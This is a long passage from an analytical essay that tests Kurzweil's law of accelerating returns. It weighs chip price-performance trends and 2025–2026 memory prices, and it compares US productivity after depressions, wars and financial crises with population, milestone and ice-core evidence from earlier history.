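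According to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, computing performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years between 1945 and 2000, but by 2015 it was doubling only every 2.5 years.

The effect on cost appears in Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, who extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They studied central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in personal computers and servers. They took scores from a standard set of real programs, divided them by the price of the chip, and estimated separate growth rates for three periods. Performance per dollar grew by 57 percent a year in 2000–2005, 23 percent in 2005–2015 and only 3 percent in 2015–2022. (The paper's own figures look smaller because they are base-10 logarithms.)

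The 3 percent figure is uncertain. It averages four versions of the test, and in one of them, which times single tasks involving decimal numbers, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that version, the average is about 9 percent. Chip shortages during the pandemic may also have raised prices. But three of the four versions show statistically significant slowdowns after both 2005 and 2015, so the trend for CPUs did break.

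Moore's law outlasted Dennard scaling, but it has also slowed. Transistors are approaching physical limits, and each generation of factories costs more than the last, so the price of a transistor has fallen more slowly.

### The growing cost of Moore's law

Even while Moore's law held, the industry needed more and more researchers to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a fairly steady 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. By this measure, each researcher's productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

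The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues measure productivity by percentage growth, so a modern researcher looks less productive than one in 1971 despite adding far more transistors to a chip. One can object to this measure, but it is relevant here because an exponential trend is constant percentage growth.

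Kurzweil's equations leave out these diminishing returns. By those equations, an 18-fold increase in research should have made growth 18 times as fast, but it only kept growth from slowing. The trend could therefore slow if research budgets merely stopped rising.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

A CPU is good at following long and varied lists of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same simple operation on many numbers at once, because it was originally designed to colour the pixels on a screen. This design also suits neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that neural networks mostly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the resulting table is a separate sum, so thousands of small circuits can work on different entries at the same time.

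Researchers began to use GPUs for machine learning in about 2010. Google later designed the tensor processing unit (TPU) specifically for multiplying matrices. The circuits that control which operation runs next take up 2 percent of the area of Google's second TPU, compared with about 30 percent of an Intel CPU core from the same period. This leaves more of the TPU's area for arithmetic.

Chip designers also gained speed by using shorter numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors, and circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit precision throughout and notes that real performance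 in AI may therefore be higher than its chart shows.

Growth in GPU performance per dollar at 32-bit precision slowed too. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that it was 39 percent a year between 2006 and 2015 and 21 percent a year between 2015 and 2022. At the later rate, performance per dollar doubles every 3.7 years, the same doubling time that AI Impacts found for one measure of price-performance up to early 2017.

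The research group Epoch AI has made newer estimates for AI chips by dividing the total performance of those sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

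The table compares these estimates.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2005–2023 | 1.0 |
| Best machine, Kurzweil | 2005–2023 | 1.3 |
| AI chips sold, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |
| GPUs at 32-bit precision, Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| GPUs at 32-bit precision, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
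| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21 |

Epoch AI's data also confirm that Kurzweil's formula overestimated computing power per dollar. At the end of 2025, the most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's main table, a Google TPU, delivered 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. If each calculation uses 8-bit numbers, that is 4.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 10¹⁷ for that date, more than 200 times as much. The comparison favours Kurzweil, because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, not at a market price.

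### What counts as a calculation

CPU performance per dollar rose about tenfold between 2005 and 2022. GPU performance per dollar at 32-bit precision rose about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022. Kurzweil's chart shows an 11,200-fold gain over nearly the same period. He plots the best machine of each year rather than the average one, which explains some of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from switching to different types of chip and to number formats with fewer bits.

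There is a good case for letting the measure change in this way. Buyers care about clock speeds and 32-bit arithmetic only as ways to get work done. Kurzweil wants to forecast machine intelligence, so it makes sense for him to count the operations that neural networks use. The rise of GPUs and TPUs also broadly fits his theory that new paradigms replace old ones, although these chips still use silicon transistors.

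A chart that always switches to the fastest-improving chip can show a stall only if every kind of chip stalls at once, so Kurzweil's chart does not show that CPUs nearly stopped improving after 2015. A bank that runs its accounts on CPUs cannot use the 11,200-fold gain, because a TPU cannot run ordinary accounting software. Nordhaus also changed his unit, but his benchmarks consisted of varied tasks that any general-purpose computer could perform.

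Even an average across all chips depends on how much weight GPUs get. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into a single index but did not know how much of the world's computing each did. Computing power per dollar grew by about 4 percent a year after 2015 if GPUs' share had reached 5 percent by 2022, and by 21 percent a year if it had reached half.

Some of the gains cannot continue for long. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. In a TPU that uses 2 percent of its area for control, shrinking the control circuits would free little space. Further growth at the same pace will have to come from other improvements, such as better transistors, cheaper manufacturing or a new way of computing.

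A forecaster can make a claim about computing power per dollar testable by choosing the unit, precision and pricing method in advance. Kurzweil's forecast gave a price and a date but did not precisely define a calculation. He could therefore count whichever operations best suited his forecast, but the result for 2023 was still far below it.

### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

A processor also needs memory to supply it with data, and memory was already improving more slowly than processors before AI companies began to compete for it. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the calculation speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while the speed at which memory could deliver data doubled about every 4.1 years.

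Then memory became much more expensive. Cloud companies were buying ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and manufacturers could not make enough DRAM, the working memory of computers. According to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), which draws on the market research firm TrendForce, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce expected them to rise another 90 to 95 percent in the following quarter. It expected the price of DRAM for personal computers to more than double, which Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) describes as the largest quarterly rise on record. Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, also ran short because manufacturers converted flash production lines to the more profitable DRAM.

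TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

Forecasters expect DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. TrendForce predicts an increase of 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, followed by smaller increases in 2027 that would together raise prices by 8 to 31 percent over the year (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). The head of one memory-module maker is less optimistic and says the shortage will get worse in 2027 (Han, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, 2026).

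AI processors did not follow the same pattern, at least until the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's newer GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives a growth rate of 49 percent a year, but its data end in December 2025. The data also cover only the processor modules, not the servers around them, so they leave out most of the rise in memory prices.

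By a rough calculation, the rise in memory prices could cancel a little over a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Without a 4.5-fold rise in the price of all that memory, the same equipment would have cost about 37 percent less, so the rise added nearly 60 percent to the bill. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that flash prices rose as much as DRAM prices.

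A setback of about a year does not by itself break the trend. If memory prices fall once manufacturers build new factories, the setback will barely show on a chart like Kurzweil's. The trend will have broken only if memory stays expensive or its price stops falling in the long run.

The shortage contradicts the idea that economic conditions have no effect on computing power per dollar. In Kurzweil's equations, more spending makes computing improve faster, but in 2026 a surge in spending made an essential part of every computer several times more expensive. Both effects may be real, since high prices give manufacturers the money and the incentive to expand. New factories take years to build, however, and Kurzweil's equations include neither that delay nor any limit on production in the meantime.

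## The Great Depression, the world wars and American productivity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil says that after every recession, including the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession. This requires growth to stay above its usual rate until the economy has made up what it lost. American productivity was on or above its earlier path after the Depression, but the Second World War, the slowdown after 1973 and the financial crisis of 2008 fit the claim much less well.

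Economists often measure technical progress in a whole economy by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory makes 5 percent more goods with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. The remainder therefore includes better organisation as well as new technology, along with any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

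### Productivity during the Depression

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. The table shows the growth rates he calculated from data that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961.

| TFP growth, percent a year | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1941–1948 |
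|---|---|---|---|
| Private economy outside farming | 2.02 | 2.31 | 1.29 |
| Telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| Electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 | 5.87 |
| Railways | 1.63 | 2.91 | 2.56 |

The result depends on the choice of years. Measured productivity usually falls in a slump, because firms keep machines and staff they aren't fully using, and rises again in the recovery. Kendrick had compared 1929 with 1937, when 14.3 percent of the workforce was still unemployed, and found slower growth than in the 1920s. Field instead used 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent and war production was still small. By the end of that year, the government had spent only 2.5 percent of what it would spend on the military over 1941–1945.

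Progress came from many industries. Railways raised their productivity, mostly by reorganising, while their capital stock shrank. Chemical companies developed nylon, Teflon and Lucite. Governments helped hauliers and distributors by building roads, which raised the value of streets and highways from 6.5 to 10.7 percent of the private capital stock. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field adds that factories were also finishing a switch to electric power that had mostly taken place in the 1920s.

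Companies also kept hiring researchers in the 1930s, even as they cut production. American manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. This helps to explain how technology could advance through a depression even if, as Kurzweil's equations imply, progress depends on spending. Companies in another depression might choose differently.

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) revised Field's estimate downward. Its main objection is that Kendrick largely ignored improvements in education. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. If a better-educated clerk replaces a less educated one in the same job, Kendrick's method records no change in labour and so counts any extra output as TFP growth. Bakker and colleagues corrected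 for this and also measured the services of different kinds of capital more carefully.

Their corrections reduce TFP growth in the private economy, including farming, from 2.27 to 1.86 percent a year for 1929–1941. That is slower than the 1.98 percent they give for 1948–1960 and the 2.21 percent for 1960–1973, but faster than in any earlier period they studied, back to 1899. Much of the 1929–1941 growth came from unglamorous sectors. Their figures imply that wholesale and retail trade alone contributed about 27 percent of it.

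Field now puts TFP growth in the 1930s at almost 3 percent a year, partly because he adjusts for the unemployment that remained in 1941. Bakker and colleagues reject this adjustment. Unemployment in 1941 was only 6 percent if people on government relief projects are counted as employed. Factory wages also rose by 10.6 percent that year, which suggests that employers were already short of workers. Bakker and colleagues have the stronger case, but the ranking of decades matters little for Kurzweil's claim. By either estimate, TFP grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, so its level in 1941 was at least as high as it would have been on the earlier trend.

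There is even some evidence that productivity rebounded within the decade. Bakker and colleagues cite research by Robert Inklaar and others, who found that measured TFP in manufacturing fell between 1929 and 1933 mainly because firms kept idle workers and machines. As firms put these back to work between 1933 and 1937, measured TFP grew much faster than the underlying technology, and the gap between the two had closed by the eve of the war. This is close to Kurzweil's picture of a temporary cycle around a steady trend.

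Output and employment recovered much more slowly. Unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929, and in 1941 it was still about two or three times as high, depending on the estimate. According to Field, the remaining gap closed only when the government began spending on the war.

### Factories in the Second World War

American factories produced more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and some became much more efficient with practice. In one ten-month period, shipyards halved the hours they needed to build a Victory cargo ship. Many economists have concluded that this experience laid the foundations of post-war prosperity, but Field thinks the war lowered productivity in manufacturing and that most of the lessons were of little use afterwards.

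*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing rose by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.40 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. If the pre-war growth had continued, manufacturing TFP in 1948 would have been more than a third higher than it was. The paper treats both 1941 and 1948 as peacetime years. It adjusts manufacturing output for inflation using the prices of consumer goods, and measures labour by employment and weekly hours. Its measure of capital includes both the capital that companies owned and the plants that the government built for them, which by 1944 had increased manufacturing capital by about half. Labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3.

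Manufacturing productivity fell fastest during the fighting, by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, according to Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Manufacturers had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber supply, and German submarines halted the tankers that carried oil to the east coast. Factories often stood idle for lack of parts, so managers hoarded materials, which made the shortages worse.

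Field's example of heavy bombers shows how productivity can rise for each product and still fall overall when factories switch products. The cost of each B-24 fell as workers gained experience. When a factory switched to the B-29, its cost per plane started much higher, then fell with practice too. Over their production runs, B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s. The B-29 flew farther and carried more, but nobody can say whether it was worth three B-24s, because the government was the only buyer. If it was, productivity did not fall. Wartime statisticians avoided the problem by assuming that munitions prices were constant.

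The yearly figures for the war are therefore uncertain, and the economist Robert Gordon, among others, remains sceptical of Field's argument. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is safer, because by 1948 factories were again selling mostly to ordinary buyers, but the result depends heavily on how useful the wartime plants were in peacetime. Field's measure of capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, which alone takes 2 percentage points a year off TFP growth. Without that capital, his figures would show a small rise in TFP, though growth would still have been far slower than before the war.

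The rest of the economy did better. In Kendrick's data, TFP outside farming still grew by 1.29 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, but this left it about 7 percent below the path it had followed since 1929. Growth after 1948 was only slightly faster than before the war. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the extra growth had raised TFP by about 6 percent by 1973, enough to offset most of the shortfall. The two series are not strictly comparable, but they indicate a slow recovery that took about 25 years.

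### Wartime research contracts

The war also changed how the United States paid for research. Before 1940 the federal government funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. It then created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

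Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of these contracts to compare patenting in the places that received them. For each county and field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, they calculated the share of patents from 1941–1948 that OSRD had funded, then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970. Patenting followed the same trend where the share was high as where it was low before the war, but diverged afterwards. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970.

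Middlesex County is an extreme case. It includes Cambridge, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main wartime radar laboratory, and OSRD funded 45.5 percent of the county's communications patents. The county's patenting in that field rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back when the war ended. By 1965 it was more than ten times its pre-war level.

Officials might have sent money to places that were about to grow anyway. This is less likely because the trends matched before 1940 and because OSRD chose projects by their value in winning the war. A harder problem is that the method measures gaps between places. If an inventor moves from Ohio to Cambridge, the gap widens even though the country has gained no inventors. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared countries, and found that after the war American patenting pulled away from foreign patenting in the technologies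 OSRD had funded. Their foreign data come from Britain and France, where the war did much more damage, so European losses may explain part of the difference.

Field's results and those of the patent study can both be right, because he measures how efficiently factories were working by 1948, while the study counts patents over the following two decades. Field grants that wartime work on radar, welding and light metals helped civilian industry, though he thinks such cases were few. The history of computing fits the patent findings, since governments at war paid for much of the move to electronics. In both accounts, the war had lasting effects. Manufacturing lost years of productivity growth, and American invention moved permanently towards electronics and communications.

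### The First World War and the influenza of 1918

Evidence on the First World War is thinner. Field cites a 1946 government study that found labour productivity in American manufacturing lower in 1919 than in 1914. In the data of Bakker and colleagues, TFP growth in six sectors fell by at least 2 percentage points between the 1900s and the 1910s, then rose by an average of 4.8 points in the 1920s. But productivity surged across manufacturing in the 1920s as factories adopted electric motors, so recovery from the war can explain only part of the improvement.

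The influenza pandemic of 1918 overlapped with the end of the First World War. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) uses monthly patent applications in 50 large American cities between 1910 and 1926 to test whether restrictions such as school closures, bans on gatherings and quarantine harmed invention by keeping people apart. The restrictions lasted between 28 and 170 days in total, and the study compares cities that had more than 90 days of them with cities that had fewer.

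Cities with longer restrictions did not produce fewer patents during the pandemic. From April 1919 onward, relative to earlier levels, they produced 7 to 12 percent more than the other cities. Patenting had followed similar trends in the two groups beforehand, and the result holds after adjustments for regional growth. Berkes and colleagues suggest that longer restrictions protected businesses from disruption, since the effect was larger for patents with several inventors and for those owned by companies.

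This tests the effect of the restrictions but not of the disease itself, because influenza reached every city in the sample and left no uninfected city for comparison. The timing of patenting offers a little more evidence. Across the 50 cities, patenting peaked in early 1917, fell as the country mobilised for war, and rebounded sharply from October or November 1918, when influenza deaths were at their highest. The pandemic clearly did not prevent a recovery, but the war was ending in the same weeks, and nobody can tell how much stronger the recovery would have been without influenza.

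### The slowdown after 1973

The largest break in American productivity growth after 1945 came without a world war or a depression. TFP outside farming grew 1.47 percent a year in 1950–1964 and 0.89 percent in 1964–1972, according to Gordon's estimates, which Field reproduces. Growth then fell to 0.16 percent in 1972–1979 and recovered only to 0.59 percent in 1979–1988 and 0.79 percent in 1988–1996. Moses Abramovitz and Paul David give an even lower estimate of 0.04 percent a year for 1966–1989.

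By Gordon's figures, TFP rose by about 14 percent between 1972 and 1996. It would have risen by 42 percent at its 1950–1964 rate, so by 1996 it was a fifth below its earlier path. This slowdown was more serious than a recession that leaves an economy on a lower but parallel path, because the gap widened every year.

The slowdown is a problem for Kurzweil's argument, which needs a steady exponential economy underneath the business cycle. He could reply that he was writing about recessions and that this was a change in the trend itself, but then he would be conceding that the trend was not steady. The slowdown also shows that productivity can be only loosely tied to computing, since the cost of computing in Nordhaus's data fell by at least 22 percent a year throughout these decades. Field found that most of the improvement in TFP growth after 1995 came from computers, software and telecommunications,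 whereas the gains of the 1930s had been spread across the economy.

### Recoveries after financial crises

The recession of 2008 is a more direct test, because it began with an identifiable shock. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019, compared with an average of 2.1 percent since 1947. After those twelve years, output per hour was about 7 percent below where average growth would have put it. Newer figures from the bureau show growth of 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, which is too close to the average to recover more than a little of the loss.

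TFP shows a similar pattern, growing by 0.6 percent a year in 2007–2019 and by 1.0 percent a year in 2019–2025, according to the bureau's March 2026 release. The financial crisis may not have caused the whole shortfall, since other things could have slowed productivity growth in the same years.

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) examines output after crises in a large set of rich and poor countries. It finds a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant rebound after financial crises. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) puts the lasting losses across 190 countries at 5 percent of output after a balance-of-payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 percent after a banking crisis and 15 percent when both happen together. For an economy that normally grows 2 percent a year, a 10 percent loss is about five years of growth.

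Cerra and Saxena found the same result for ordinary recessions in updated data for 1974 to 2012. Growth typically returned to its old rate, but output stayed below its old path. They also found that countries do not usually have unsustainable booms before crises, which weakens the objection that the old path was too high.

Estimates of how long a loss lasts can depend on the statistical method. *Is economic recovery a myth?* repeated the analysis with a method less sensitive to errors in the model. It found losses of up to 9 percent after an average banking crisis, with no recovery within seven years. Signs of a later recovery were not statistically significant.

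The way economists estimate the trend can also make an economy appear to snap back to it. Many calculate potential output by smoothing actual output, so several bad years lower the estimate. Cerra and Saxena point out that after 2008, the gap between actual and potential output in the United States closed largely because economists lowered their estimates of potential output. A test of Kurzweil's claim therefore has to compare the economy with the path projected before the crisis.

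### Kling's test

Kurzweil's wider claim is that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. In an essay he introduced on Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling wrote that this "to me would imply" that productivity growth also doubles every decade, which can be checked against official statistics. On his figures, growth of 3.5 percent a year up to 2005 would rise to 7 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 14 percent from 2015 to 2025. Kurzweil did not make this forecast himself.

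Productivity growth came nowhere near Kling's rates, which would have raised output per hour more than sevenfold in twenty years. Growth at the long-run average of 2.1 percent a year would have raised it by about half, and actual growth between 2007 and 2019 was below that average. *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows that output per hour fell 1.5 percent in 2022, then rose 2.1 percent in 2023, 2.9 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025.

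Kurzweil can fairly reject the inference. Barkley Rosser, commenting on Kling's post, objected that innovation could double without any rise in productivity growth if each new innovation added less than the one before. The chip industry's growing need for researchers is an example of diminishing returns. Kurzweil's appendix says only that the growing power of technology produces exponential growth in the economy, and steady growth of 2 percent a year is exponential.

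The defence leaves his claim of a doubling every decade without an obvious test, since neither patents nor productivity figures show such a doubling. Kling also asked how anyone could tell that the economy was on a path to much faster growth before that growth had nearly arrived. Kling's own version could at least be checked in 2015, ten years before the largest gains were due, and productivity growth had by then fallen far short of its forecast.

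## Plagues, wars and collapses before industry

Kurzweil claims that technology has accelerated ever since people first made tools, but good economic statistics cover little more than the last two centuries. For earlier times, historians have rough estimates of population, lists of important events and a few physical traces, such as metal dust in polar ice. World population growth accelerated over the long run, but the acceleration stopped for centuries at a time, and it ended in the 1960s.

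### World population as a hyperbola

Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food and space, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might do the opposite because they can communicate and cooperate. If the growth rate of a population N is proportional to N itself, then

dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t), with K = 1/c. The population doubles each time the period remaining until the date t₀ halves, and at t₀ it becomes infinite.

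They fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was almost exactly this hyperbola, with a typical error of 7 percent, and it put t₀ at 13 November 2026. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict that date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation. An invention costs the same whether ten people or ten million use it. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, so it should improve technology twice as fast. If A is the level of technology, p the population and g the research productivity of each person, then

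(dA/dt)/A = gp

Kremer adds an assumption from the economist Thomas Malthus, that people turn any gain in output into more children until income per person falls back to subsistence. Output is Ap^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. For income per person to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

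The growth rate of population is again proportional to its level. The table gives some of the estimates that Kremer used to test this.

| Period | World population at start (millions) | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1–200 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 200–400 | 190 | 0 |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1200–1300 | 360 | 0 |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | −0.03 |
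| 1400–1500 | 350 | 0.19 |
| 1600–1650 | 545 | 0 |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0 |

The growth rate of world population rose more than 400-fold over twelve thousand years, so no exponential with a constant rate fits the whole period. But the rise was far from continuous. Population grew more slowly from 200 BC to AD 1000 than from 1000 to 500 BC, even though the world had three to five times as many people as in 1000 BC. Kremer links the later standstills to the Mongol invasions, the Black Death, and the Thirty Years War together with the collapse of China's Ming dynasty.

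These setbacks lasted for centuries. Between 1000 and 1200, world population grew by 0.15 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about 570 million in 1500, but Kremer's figure is 425 million, a quarter lower. Population caught up with the earlier path only around 1800. On a logarithmic chart of the whole table, the shortfall in 1500 would be about 4 percent of the height and easy to miss.

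The data are also weaker than the close fit suggests. For the year 1, the formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives 95 million people, little more than half of Kremer's 170 million. Estimates of world output add almost no independent evidence. The economist Brad De Long estimated income in earlier periods from population growth, because the two had risen together between about 1850 and 1950 (Hanson 2000). The historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 draw heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer used, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

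### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts of evolutionary and technological milestones, from the first stars or the origin of life to the internet. Each chart plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev tested one of these charts, which Kurzweil had based on a list of 27 milestones by Theodore Modis. Korotayev converted each gap between milestones into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year. The rate closely followed 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the date, a formula that becomes infinite in 2029. He repeated this with 20 turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources. The two lists share few events for long stretches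 of prehistory, yet Panov's gave nearly the same curve, which becomes infinite in 2027. Each curve accounted for about 99.9 percent of the variation.

Such a fit is less impressive than it looks. The milestones range in age from 10 billion years to five years, and the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the milestone's age. Only old milestones can be followed by long gaps, so almost any list that covers the whole range will slope the same way. The constant of about 2 means that each gap is roughly half the time left until the 2020s. An author who picked events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago would produce the same pattern, with the value becoming infinite at the date of writing.

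In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests why authors might choose events this way. People remember the recent past in more detail, and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go. A historian in 1525 could have listed printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber also made his own list, which converges around 2040, and warned readers not to trust it because he would like to live to see the event. Kurzweil used lists by several people to guard against personal bias, but they were all his contemporaries and would share this bias towards the recent past.

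Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, partly accepts the objection. He replies that people do not forget events as important as the domestication of fire, and that his curve depends mostly on six milestones since the Renaissance, a period recent enough for historians to remember all the major ones. The second reply may protect his forecast, but six recent milestones cannot show that change has accelerated for 700,000 years. His method is also circular. He treats his milestones as equally important and calculates how much complexity each one added by dividing its importance by the time until the next, so closely spaced milestones count as faster change by definition. Unlike Kurzweil, he predicts that the gaps will now lengthen and that the next milestone comparable to AI will come around 2050.

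### Roman lead in Greenland ice

Ice cores provide evidence of past metal production that does not depend on human memory. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* explains that lead is a useful guide to this production because lead and silver occur together in the ore galena. Roman smelters heated the ore to about 1,200°C, which released lead into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland.

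Earlier researchers had only 18 samples from Greenland for the years between 1100 BC and AD 800. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured lead almost continuously along more than 400 metres of ice, at about twelve points for each year of the Roman era. They dated the ice to within one or two years by counting its annual layers, and used a model of winds to estimate how much lead Europe emitted.

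Emissions fell when war spread to mining regions and usually rose again afterwards. They dropped at the start of the First Punic War in 264 BC, then recovered as Carthage minted silver to pay its mercenaries. Revolts and civil wars in the last decades of the Roman Republic kept them low. Under the early emperors, peace and new mines in northern Spain and Germany raised them nearly fourfold.

This period of high production ended when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, broke out in 165. It killed an estimated 7 to 10 million people, about a fifth of the empire's population, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. Miners died or fled, and the survivors needed less metal. Emissions fell sharply, reaching their lowest point during the political crisis and second great plague of the third century. The first major recovery came around 750,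 when mining resumed in France and Britain, nearly 600 years after the Antonine plague began.

The plague can't explain all six centuries. By the late third century the Roman mint had reduced the silver in its main coin to under 4 percent, and the empire then moved mostly to gold and copper money, so demand for silver also fell. The location of the mines also affects the record, because lead from mines east of the Rhine was up to five times as likely to reach the Greenland site as lead from southern Spain. The ice records how much metal people smelted, but Kurzweil's claim is about how good their methods were, and smelters could have kept their skills while producing far less.

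Over a longer period, production rose far above its earlier level. *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth* reports that lead pollution rose 250- to 300-fold between the early Middle Ages and the 1970s, with dips during plagues, wars and famines. The rise averaged just over 0.4 percent a year. Its later part includes pollution from burning fossil fuels, so metal production alone grew by less.

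### The Black Death

The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europeans between 1347 and 1352. Arctic lead pollution also fell during those years, according to Cosmos' *Arctic ice reveals 1500 years of progress and pollution*. The Roman-era decline in lead pollution lasted longer, and McConnell and colleagues conclude from this that Roman society was less resilient than medieval Europe.

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reviews economic research on the plague. The plague first disrupted trade and farming, and higher prices cancelled out much of the early rise in money wages. Workers gained later, because fewer of them shared the same land. In England, real wages roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century. Output per person rose, but total output fell. The income gains lasted only in parts of Europe, mainly the north-west, and faded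 elsewhere as the population recovered.

Expensive labour may also have encouraged labour-saving technology. The historian David Herlihy argued that the high wages of scribes gave inventors a reason to develop printing. Landowners turned arable fields into sheep pasture, which needed fewer workers. But Johannes Gutenberg began printing only around 1450, a century after the plague arrived. Egypt also lost a large share of its people to the plague, without a comparable increase in invention. High wages may have helped in Europe, but they were not enough alone.

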